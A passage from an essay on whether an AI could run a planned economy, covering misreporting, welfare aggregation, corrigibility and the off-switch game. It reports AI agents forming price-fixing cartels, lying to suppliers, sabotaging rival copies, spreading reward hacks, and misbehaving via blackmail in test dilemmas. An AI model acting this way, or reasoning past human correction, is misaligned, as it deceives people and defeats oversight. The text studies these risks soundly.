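A superintelligence could not find an exception to the theorem, but the theorem does not cover every kind of vote. When there are only two options, nobody gains by lying in a majority vote. Nor does anyone gain by lying if a town is choosing the temperature of its swimming pool, everyone prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite, and the planner picks the middle favourite. Drawing one ballot at random also gives nobody a reason to lie, but it is a terrible way to make important decisions, such as choosing a hospital. In a large town, few people know enough about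 everyone else's votes to profit from a lie.

### Watching instead of asking

A planner could also stop relying on what people tell it. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, note that phones already track people's movements, activities and preferences. But they expect people to manipulate this information, just as some drivers put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. They think this would be hard to detect because the planner must take the information it receives as given.

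That seems too pessimistic about firms. A mill that claims to have made 100 tonnes of steel should also have used the right amount of ore and electricity and filled the right number of lorries. Falsifying all of those records is much harder than writing a false number on a form. If hiding tiles gains the warehouse keeper 10 and the fine is 50, she has reason to be honest if she expects the planner to catch her more than one time in five. An AI that could easily check every warehouse would need only a small fine. It could also replace the keeper with a machine, which has no private interest in the tiles unless its training has given it one.

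An audit cannot measure how much Ana wants a bridge. The planner might estimate it from how often she makes the long drive to the other bank, or from her messages to a sister who lives there. But once she knows the planner uses her drives as evidence, she may drive there more often. Her behaviour is then another kind of report, though it is harder to fake than a direct statement.

Some people may avoid doing things because the planner is watching. If a man fears that asking for help with his drinking will affect which jobs he gets, he may not ask. He then goes without treatment, and the planner underestimates how many people need it. Nobody knows how large such effects would be under a planner that watched everyone all the time.

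Even if the planner never misused what it learned, many people would hate having it read their messages, and a planner that aims at welfare should count that as a harm. Under Clarke's rule, Ana has to reveal only one number. It therefore makes sense to audit firms closely but ask people what they want, even if the planner could guess their answers quite well.

### Would anyone still work?

People can also hide their ability. A surgeon who could perform eight operations a week but earns the same for five may say that five is her limit. The planner could demand more from anyone who proves capable of it, but that would give people a reason to hide what they can do, which is the ratchet effect again. In Freixas and colleagues' model, the planner must leave a productive firm some profit, or the firm will pass itself off as an unproductive one. Similarly, a planner that needs the surgeon's effort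 and cannot observe her ability has to let her gain from using it, which means accepting some inequality.

Lost effort matters less as machines do more of the work. If everyone works a tenth less, output falls by about 6% when people account for 60% of production, but by only about 0.5% when they account for 5%. In the second case, the planner could give everyone equal shares without losing much output.

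The loss could be much larger if everything else has to wait for the remaining human work. If a human doctor must approve a new drug, a doctor who takes a month off can leave an automated factory idle. The planner could pay her more, but if most goods are free, extra money may not tempt her. It might have to offer something still scarce, such as a better seat at the theatre or a house with a view of the sea.

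## What would it aim at, and who would decide?

Suppose everyone did their work and reported their stocks accurately, and the planner knew what each person would give up for more of any good. It still could not choose between a hip replacement for one person and ten years of piano lessons for another, because "human welfare" is too vague a goal to settle the choice. Somebody has to specify what makes a person's life go better, and how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

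A market can operate without anyone deciding what it should aim at. As *Max* points out, the usual claim that competitive markets are optimal assumes that whatever people choose is good for them, and "optimal" means only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. An economy in which one man owns nearly everything can meet that standard. The most modest Pigovian Max could also avoid choosing an aim, by taxing harms and monopoly profits and leaving buyers and sellers to split the rest as they would have anyway. Once it treats poor buyers differently from rich ones, it needs an objective function, a quantity its designers build it to maximize.

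### What is good for one person

Imagine a man of thirty, Dan, who drinks more than he means to and has saved nothing for old age. If his choices show what is good for him, an idea economists call revealed preference, the planner should leave him alone. Parson thinks this idea is a powerful foundation for a liberal state, because it stops other people from deciding how Dan should live, but he also thinks it is obviously false in many cases. People regret not saving, and many businesses make their money from impulse and weak will.

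If the planner should go by what Dan wants on reflection, it should give more weight to what he says on Sunday morning than to what he orders on Friday night. On Sunday he says he would like to drink less and save a tenth of his pay, so the planner should help him do both.

A planner that aimed only to make him feel good would add up the good and bad hours over his lifetime. It might favour the pub, because Friday nights are fun and he may get used to being a poor pensioner. It might rate a drug that kept him cheerful all day even higher, though most people would not call that a good life.

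Other philosophers list things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as health, friendship, knowledge and security. This explains what is wrong with the drug. But the pub is bad for Dan's liver and good for his friendships, and a list alone does not rank health against friendship. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, and a monk and a bandleader would choose different things.

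More data about Dan would not settle which account is right, though a superintelligence might argue about it better than philosophers have. The disagreement matters less than it seems because all four accounts favour treating a child's malaria, and a planner could spend years on cases like that before it had to decide about Dan's pension.

Parson prefers that Max aim at people's considered wishes. Max would not forbid Dan a drink, but it might raise the price of each one as the evening went on and put the extra money towards his pension or medical care. An assistant called Mini-Max would learn what Dan wants by watching and asking him, and would pass on only what Max needs to set prices. Dan could correct the assistant, which is a real protection, but it is hard to say when it should take his word. If he tells it on Friday to stop interfering, he may be giving in to temptation or he may have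 changed his mind. If the assistant always assumes he is giving in, it is no longer working for him.

### Adding people up

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for society based on the well-being of every person. The obvious way to produce a ranking is to ask everyone to rank the outcomes and then combine their lists.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society and also meet four conditions that look harmless, unless it makes one person a dictator. Society then follows that person's preferences whatever anyone else wants. The first condition is that the rule must work however people rank the options. Second, society's ranking must be consistent, so if it puts a clinic above a school and the school above a library, it must put the clinic above the library. Third, if everybody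 prefers one option to another, society must too. Fourth, society's ranking of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem was about lying, but majority voting can give inconsistent results even when everyone is honest. Suppose Ana's order is clinic, school, library, Ben's is school, library, clinic, and Chloe's is library, clinic, school. Two of the three prefer the clinic to the school, two prefer the school to the library, and two prefer the library to the clinic, so the votes don't produce a consistent ranking.

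Rankings leave out how much people care, and the economist John Harsanyi used gambles to measure this. Suppose Chloe would be equally happy with the clinic for certain or with a gamble that gives her the library nine times in ten and the school otherwise. On a scale where the school, her worst option, is 0 and the library, her best, is 1, the clinic is worth 0.9 to her. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's scores if three conditions hold. Each person's choices between gambles must fit such a scale, society's choices must fit one too, and society must be indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is.

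This is the best-known formal argument for adding welfare up, but it does not supply the weights. Ana's scale also runs from 0 to 1, and her gambles don't show whether her 1 is as much well-being as Chloe's. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing between societies, with an equal chance of becoming any person in the chosen one, and argued that they would pick the society with the highest average well-being. But to work out that average, they would still have to compare Ana's well-being with Chloe's.

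Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 to judging a society's gambles the way one person would judge their own. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two equally sick patients, Ana and Ben. The sum of their scores is the same whether the planner gives the dose to Ana or tosses a coin, but many people think the coin is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that Ben's resentment at having had no chance belongs in his score, but then the planner has to count such feelings in every decision.

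Even people who agree to add can disagree about who should get what. Suppose a planner can give two people incomes of 10 and 100, or of 30 and 60. A common method scores each income c as

c^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

and adds the scores. The number ε (epsilon) measures aversion to inequality. At 0 only the total matters, and as ε rises, an extra pound counts for less the richer its recipient is. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use the logarithm of c instead.)

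| ε | Score of 10 and 100 | Score of 30 and 60 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 10 and 100 |
| 0.4 | 33.05 | 32.27 | 10 and 100 |
| 0.5 | 26.32 | 26.45 | 30 and 60 |

The choice flips when ε is about 0.48. An extra pound for someone with 10 counts 2.5 times as much as a pound for someone with 100 if ε is 0.4, and 3.2 times as much if it is 0.5. Two people could hold those views and hardly notice that they disagreed, but whether the poorer person's income triples depends on which of them sets ε.

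ε depends partly on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives, a factual question that a planner might study far better than economists have. It also depends on whether society should care more about a gain because it goes to somebody badly off, and no study of spending can settle that judgement.

### Four numbers to vote on

Parson thinks people could decide most of this by setting four numbers. The first is aversion to inequality. The second is a discount rate, which sets how much the future counts. At 1% a year, a benefit a century from now counts 37% as much as the same benefit today, and at 3% it counts 5% as much. The third is aversion to risk, and the fourth is the weight given to material consumption relative to other goods, such as a clean environment. He expects the fourth to have the largest effect on the size of the economy.

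He suggests setting the four numbers democratically. A legislature could write them into law and revise them from time to time. Parties could campaign on them, juries of randomly chosen citizens could set them, or legislators could state broad aims and leave the figures to an expert agency.

The idea is attractive because people already argue about inequality and the environment, and four numbers are few enough to debate in public. Voting on one of them would be like voting on the temperature of the swimming pool, where nobody gains by lying about their favourite if the middle one wins. But votes on whole packages of four can produce a cycle in which each package loses to another, as happened with the clinic, the school and the library. The numbers also overlap. In Harsanyi's argument, a person has an equal chance of being anyone, so aversion to inequality is the same thing as aversion to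 risk, and voters who set the two differently would be contradicting themselves.

Few voters could say whether they want an ε of 0.4 or 0.5. The planner would have to show them the incomes each would produce, so they would depend on its forecasts, as the citizens of Banks's habitats depend on the hub. The four numbers also don't specify whose welfare counts, for example whether to include foreigners, animals or people not yet born. They don't include any rights either, so a sum can justify ruining one person if enough others each gain a little. Parson says that a liberal state has to use some kind of sum, but a state could also forbid the planner to do certain things whatever the sum is, as constitutions limit what majorities can do.

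Parson worries most about capture. He warns that although Max is supposed to stop firms from earning money through market power, the process of setting its goal offers an opportunity for the same behaviour that "overwhelms all others". In the example above, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.4 gives the richer person 100 instead of 60. Anyone who could bias the planner even slightly might become immensely rich or reshape society, and Max's appearance of neutrality could hide the bias.

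Limiting the political choice to a few public numbers helps, because a lobbyist cannot write a loophole for one steelworks into a discount rate. But companies could still influence the many technical steps between those numbers and a price. If the steelworks persuaded an engineer to halve the estimated harm from its smoke, it would gain more than it could from most elections, and hardly anyone would notice. Parson recommends vigilance, transparency and a way for injured people to seek redress, but concedes that he can offer little more at this level of generality.

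### Groups that decide with an AI's help

Voters might make better choices if an AI helped them reach agreement. Tessler and colleagues tested a system for this, the Habermas Machine, in a large British study in 2024. People write their opinions on an issue, and a language model drafts a statement for the whole group. They criticise the draft, and the model revises it.

According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system was better than human mediators at helping people find common ground, and it left groups less divided than before. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to each group's size, but the drafts it revised after criticism tended to give minorities more than proportional weight. This may be only a courtesy in a discussion, but a planner that did the same with a budget would change how money is distributed.

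Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested groups that did have a budget. In groups of three, 879 people helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, everyone proposed a split between three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and proposed again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final payments. The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, compared two ways of instructing one model against having no facilitator.

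The AI did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because agreement was already high. In the first round, the typical group scored 91 out of 100 after its discussion. But it did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one kind of facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the other. Nobody had told the model to favour or oppose any charity. Transcripts suggest that it kept restating participants' proposed splits, which made some unusual ones look more authoritative.

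Most participants preferred having the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the three members contributed no more equally than they did without it. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI was shifting the money.

Parisi and colleagues found these shifts in an exploratory analysis, and they did not compare the AI with human facilitators, who might steer groups just as much. A five-minute exercise among strangers is also very different from setting a national budget. Still, a shift of 5.5 percentage points in a £200 billion health budget would move £11 billion, and the participants liked the process and were unaware that it had shifted anything. Asking voters whether they are satisfied would therefore be a poor way to detect capture. It would be much better to compare the decisions of groups that used the AI with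 those of groups that did not, as this experiment did.

People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Dan's assistant could do that for him, but someone would first have to decide whether it should represent what he wants on Friday or what he wants on Sunday.

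### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about how to make a superintelligence safe, didn't want today's voters or programmers to set its goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and act on that where those wishes agree.

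In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew, so giving him box A does not help him. Yudkowsky wanted to extend this from facts to values. People in the past accepted slavery, and he thought later generations might be just as appalled by something that seems normal now. An AI that followed fixed principles would preserve such mistakes forever.

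He also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the AI's goal. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and worry that they might be wrong about something. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same job. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he would accept and that would still lead him from a bad starting point to what they see as the truth. The best they can do is tell him to work out what everybody would want if they knew more and thought more. He would give them the same advice, so both sides can build the same machine.

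The agreement rests on each side expecting a wiser humanity to agree with it, and they can't both be right. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether careful projects would still have something to fight about. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge and that such a system would be very hard to build.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should do less where people disagree. In his first sketch, stopping something took less agreement than bringing it about, and a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still requires that most people would want the same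 things. For instance, nearly everyone might agree that they do not want an AI to turn them into paperclips.

That is a sensible safeguard for an AI that can decline to act, but a planner often cannot. If half of this wiser humanity would give the last hospital bed to the youngest patient and half to the sickest, somebody still has to get the bed tonight. The planner would need a default rule for such cases, and people would have a reason to fight over that rule. Yudkowsky probably did not have a planner in mind, since he thought humanity's wiser self should choose a small set of background rules that people can understand, instead of optimising every detail of their lives.

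It would also be hard to check that the AI had extrapolated correctly. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protests, though he thought an AI needed different precautions. He also expected that even a very good future would contain things that horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. If so, people horrified by a planner's decisions could not tell from their horror whether it was wiser than they were or had gone wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would catch an obvious disaster, but would have to decide alone whether something shocking was moral progress.

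### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to the planner even if it had the right aim and pursued it perfectly. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, works in a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. He imagines a person facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at his discretion. The person can walk through whichever she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. The Romans thought a slave with an easygoing master was in the same position.

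Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". In his view, citizens are free under a government only if they can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it, and a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt. He thinks the AI would have to be unable to harm people, and that even a guarantee that it would never want to would not be enough. He therefore sees strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence.

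Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, which many who value freedom would reject. He also imagines a future humanity so decadent that it decides to protect its luxuries by attacking any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. An AI would stop this if it could overrule people, but would otherwise have to let it happen. Parents have power over their children that the children cannot check, and most people accept this. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with being overruled for the right reasons.

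Luck's example shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters. It helps less in deciding whether to install a planner, because Luck tells the reader that the AI in his story is right, while people living under a real planner would have only its word that it was right. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

Sparrow's argument depends on the AI being too powerful to resist. Parson's Max is not superintelligent and people control it, so on this view it need not dominate anyone more than a tax office does. If Max has no will of its own, any domination would come from the people who set its numbers.

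People in existing economies are subject to domination too. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics. The worker depends on the employer's goodwill even if the employer never uses that power. Pettit also argues that people who are hungry or homeless may have to rely on charity, which exposes them to domination. A planner that guaranteed everyone food and housing would free many people from dependence on employers and landlords, but it would risk making everyone dependent on the planner.

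Pettit describes three ways a state can dominate its citizens: it can prevent them from leaving, treat similar people differently, and choose whatever laws it likes. A planner could dominate people in the same ways.

A right to leave would deal with the first, provided people had somewhere to go. Other countries may refuse to admit them, and nobody could leave a planner that ran the whole world. Opting out without leaving would also be difficult. *Max* requires the planner to have exclusive authority over the transactions it covers, because people could otherwise avoid its taxes by trading outside the system.

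Regions could also each set their own four numbers. A person who wanted more equality or more parkland would then have a reason to move, and the regions could learn from each other. But the rich would tend to move to places with a low ε, which would leave the more generous regions with less to share.

A narrow mandate gives the planner fewer ways to reward and punish. It might run freight and the power grid but have no authority over courts, elections or the press. If it also had to charge everyone the same price, as the safer Pigovian Max would, it could not single out a protester. These limits would be worth having, but a planner that could cut off a court's electricity could still pressure the judges without formal authority over them.

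The power to choose the rules is harder to contain. Pettit proposes that citizens share control over them on equal terms, through elections, courts and public protest. His test is whether someone who gets a new prison near her home has good reason to think it was just tough luck, and not the result of officials' hostility or indifference. A planner that applied a published rule to every town might pass this test more easily than a minister who might favor a friend's town, but only if people could challenge and change the rule.

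People may be unable to dismiss a superintelligent planner. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a superintelligent ruler to a fiduciary, someone like a trustee who manages another person's affairs for that person's benefit. People need not choose their fiduciary, but they must be able to end the arrangement, and a great difference in ability threatens that power. A court can dismiss a dishonest trustee because the judge can follow the accounts. If nobody could follow the planner's accounts, people might keep the legal right to dismiss it but never know when to use it.

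## Could it be trusted to pursue that aim and accept correction?

Even if a country agreed on what welfare meant and kept the legal right to dismiss its planner, developers would still have to train a machine to pursue that aim. They cannot enter "human welfare" directly, so they choose things they can measure, such as life expectancy or the number of families with warm homes, and train a system to raise them. The system might raise the numbers without helping anybody, or learn some other habit that happened to score well in training. A safe planner would therefore also need corrigibility, a readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down.

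### Picking the plan with the best score

Suppose the planner scores a thousand plans for next year's health service, and each score is the plan's true value plus an error in the planner's estimate. The plan with the highest score will tend to be both better than average and overrated. If the true values and the errors are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread, that plan delivers on average only half of its apparent advantage over a typical plan. With a standard deviation of 10 points for each, it would score about 46 points above average and deliver about 23.

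*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule. The share of the apparent gain that turns out to be real is

V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the plans' true values and E is the variance of the errors. Cutting the typical error from 10 points to 5 raises the share from 50% to 80%. Searching harder also helps, since the best of a million plans would score about 69 and deliver about 34.

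Errors in scoring plans are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. For example, a plan under which hospitals stopped recording deaths would seem to have eliminated deaths. A planner that searches through enough plans will eventually find one with such an error, and that plan will outscore all the plans that are merely good.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that if the errors are heavy-tailed, the true values are much less so, and the two are unrelated, the expected value of a plan with an extremely high score falls back to that of an average plan. Searching for such plans then achieves nothing, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that it can even set back the true goal.

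Developers often try to contain such errors by penalising a model in training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. The model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally exploit one enormous error, which greatly raises its average score while barely changing its behaviour overall. Capping the score would prevent this, because no single error could then raise the average so much.

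Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests and ambiguous in one. That is good news about those models, but it is little evidence about the errors in an estimate of a nation's welfare. Their reassuring result for light tails also assumes that errors are unrelated to true value, which they doubt holds in practice. For example, a planner that made it harder to complain would reduce complaints while also reducing people's welfare. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this overoptimisation, meaning that true value falls as the score rises.

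### What the objective leaves out

Even perfect measurements can mislead if they leave out something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a world in which people care about several things that all draw on the same limited resources, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. They proved that if the machine raises its score as far as possible, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could still take resources from something omitted and score higher.

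Suppose a planner counts food and housing but not friendship or free time. For simplicity, welfare is the sum of all four, none can be negative, and resources limit the sum of their squares to 100.

| | Food | Housing | Friendship | Free time | Planner's score | Actual welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
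| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the planner does a lot of good, because people were hungry and badly housed. But it can't tell from its score when to stop. In the last step, its score rises by about 0.1 while people lose almost 2. The planner lengthens shifts at the cannery, converts the village hall into flats and houses people wherever building is cheapest, which is seldom near their friends. These changes make friendships harder to keep up, even though the objective doesn't penalize friendship.

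An incomplete objective is certain to cause a loss only if resources are limited and something omitted can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. If better technology raised the limit in this example from 100 to 400, welfare would end at about 28 even with no friendship or free time. But that result comes from treating welfare as a simple sum, and few people would agree that plenty of food makes up for having no friends. The designers could add friendship to the objective, perhaps by counting visits, but the planner might then raise the count by arranging visits between people who dislike each other, without creating any friendships.

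Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The planner could keep everything outside its objective at the present level, so that any gain in its score would be a real gain. That is hard to do for things nobody has thought to list. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective to cover what currently matters most, while the planner changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. In the example, they would step in when all four were at 5. This works only if the planner does not waste resources or hinder people from changing its objective.

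### Why it might accept an off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a possible way round this. The machine aims at what is good for people but is unsure what that is. If someone reaches for the switch, the machine treats this as evidence that it is about to make a mistake.

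Suppose the planner is considering whether to replace a region's village clinics with one large hospital. It estimates a 60% chance that this would do 10 units of good and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead at once, it expects a gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it announces the plan first, and people stop the plan if it is bad, it expects a gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6. So it expects to do more good by not disabling the switch. The next table repeats the calculation for a more confident planner, and for people who misjudge one plan in ten.

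| Planner's confidence that the plan is good | Go ahead at once | Wait, if people never misjudge | Wait, if people misjudge one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The planner has less reason to wait as it grows more confident, and none once it is certain. If people make mistakes, a confident planner does better by ignoring them. In this example, waiting is better only while the planner thinks it is more likely to be wrong than they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch.

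*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, so the conclusion does not depend on the original paper's simplifying assumptions.

The argument that a superintelligent planner should defer to people is stronger for values than for facts. The planner would have good reason to think it knew better than the public whether a hospital saves more lives than clinics do, but less reason to think it knew how much the villagers would miss their clinic. After watching the villagers for thirty years, it might be confident about that too, and it could be wrong. If its designers never allowed for the possibility that friendship matters, no evidence would make it doubt that friendship is unimportant.

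Making the planner doubt itself more than the evidence warrants would keep it deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A planner for a whole economy would have an enormous number. They point out that the machine in their model learns only from people's use of the off switch. If it could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide.

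### Switching off the food supply

Even a planner that always obeyed could be very hard to switch off. In the off-switch game, a machine that is off does neither good nor harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. These assumptions suit a robot arm in a car factory much better than a planner that continuously balances the power grid and decides which towns get bread tonight, because switching off the planner could interrupt both services.

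The same paper requires that a machine neither block its own shutdown nor cause it. The second requirement is especially important for a machine that plans production and distribution. If it could stop work whenever it chose, it would have the bargaining power of a general strike without needing to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

A planner could become irreplaceable even if it never resisted correction. Suppose replacing it would bring months of shortages, which people count as a loss of 100, while a flaw in its objective causes a loss of 5 a year. They would be right to leave it running unless they expected the flaw to last more than twenty years. They might reach the same conclusion every year, while the people who know how to run a railway or a grain market retire and replacing the planner would do more harm.

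Several measures could make correcting or replacing the planner less disruptive. People could retrain it while it runs, or replace it in one region at a time. They could store several months of food and have each region manage without the planner for a week every year. Grid operators already keep some power stations that can start without outside electricity, in case the whole grid fails. But spare staff, full granaries and practice weeks look wasteful in a normal year, and a planner that measured only output would recommend cutting them.

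### AI shopkeepers

No AI has been given an economy to run, but several companies have had one run a shop. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic later reported that Claude lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a second phase, in which stronger models and better tools made the shop profitable, though legal problems and manipulative customers still caused trouble.

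Those were mostly failures of competence. Andon Labs' simulations show how more competent models behave. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the set-up. A model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

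Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model fixed prices less often and had stopped other deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, but made less money than its predecessor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 behaved worse again. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. It also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock.

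In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 came top of the solo version, turning $500 into an average of $11,182. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described it as the least deceptive of its recent models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in the Arena it invented quotes from rival suppliers. It also identified price-fixing as a possible breach of American competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement. Across all runs, it broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

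At least some versions of the simulation instruct the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so it may have treated lying as part of a game. A planner would have different instructions, but it would also pursue a numerical target for a long time with little supervision. These models also knew of legal and ethical limits that they went on to ignore. Good behaviour did not always cost money. OpenAI's model broke far fewer truces than Opus 5 and still finished the Arena slightly ahead of it, with about $7,400.

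Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested price-fixing more directly. Three to eight AI agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Pigovian Max relies on market prices, so it would have a serious problem if AI managers did this throughout the economy.

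A planner that divided its work among many agents might also have to stop them from fighting. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote malicious software to stop each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. But copies of the newer models often locked the others out before making peace. If a planner's water and farming agents did that during a drought, a truce two hours later might come too late.

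Agents can do damage without conflict, because copies of one model tend to act alike. When Anthropic had such agents share a computer system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether they learn reward hacking from each other. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

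When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, even though the cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected. A planner's agents might similarly learn from one another that deleting patients from a waiting list is an accepted way to shorten it.

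Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning the others. When agents saw one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents then cheating despite a warning.

The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Many experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

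Google DeepMind saw something similar among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent discovered it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining a theorem's symbols. The platform automatically stored accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the trick. Within 27 minutes they had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. According to tbreak, about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, auditing fake proofs, warning others and filing complaints, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Giving them that power, or at least a person to report to, seems an obvious improvement.

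Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about how strongly such behaviour spreads. In one case, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board that they were unlikely to find unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. That objection does not apply to Vaid's experiments, because the experimenter chose which agents saw a cheat.

### Training that carries over and training that does not

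Bad habits can spread within a model as well as between agents. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports that models that learned to cheat in training also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work. Two Claude models that Anthropic had released, however, showed none of this in the same tests. A planner that learned to falsify one statistic might become less honest in general.

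Good habits can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
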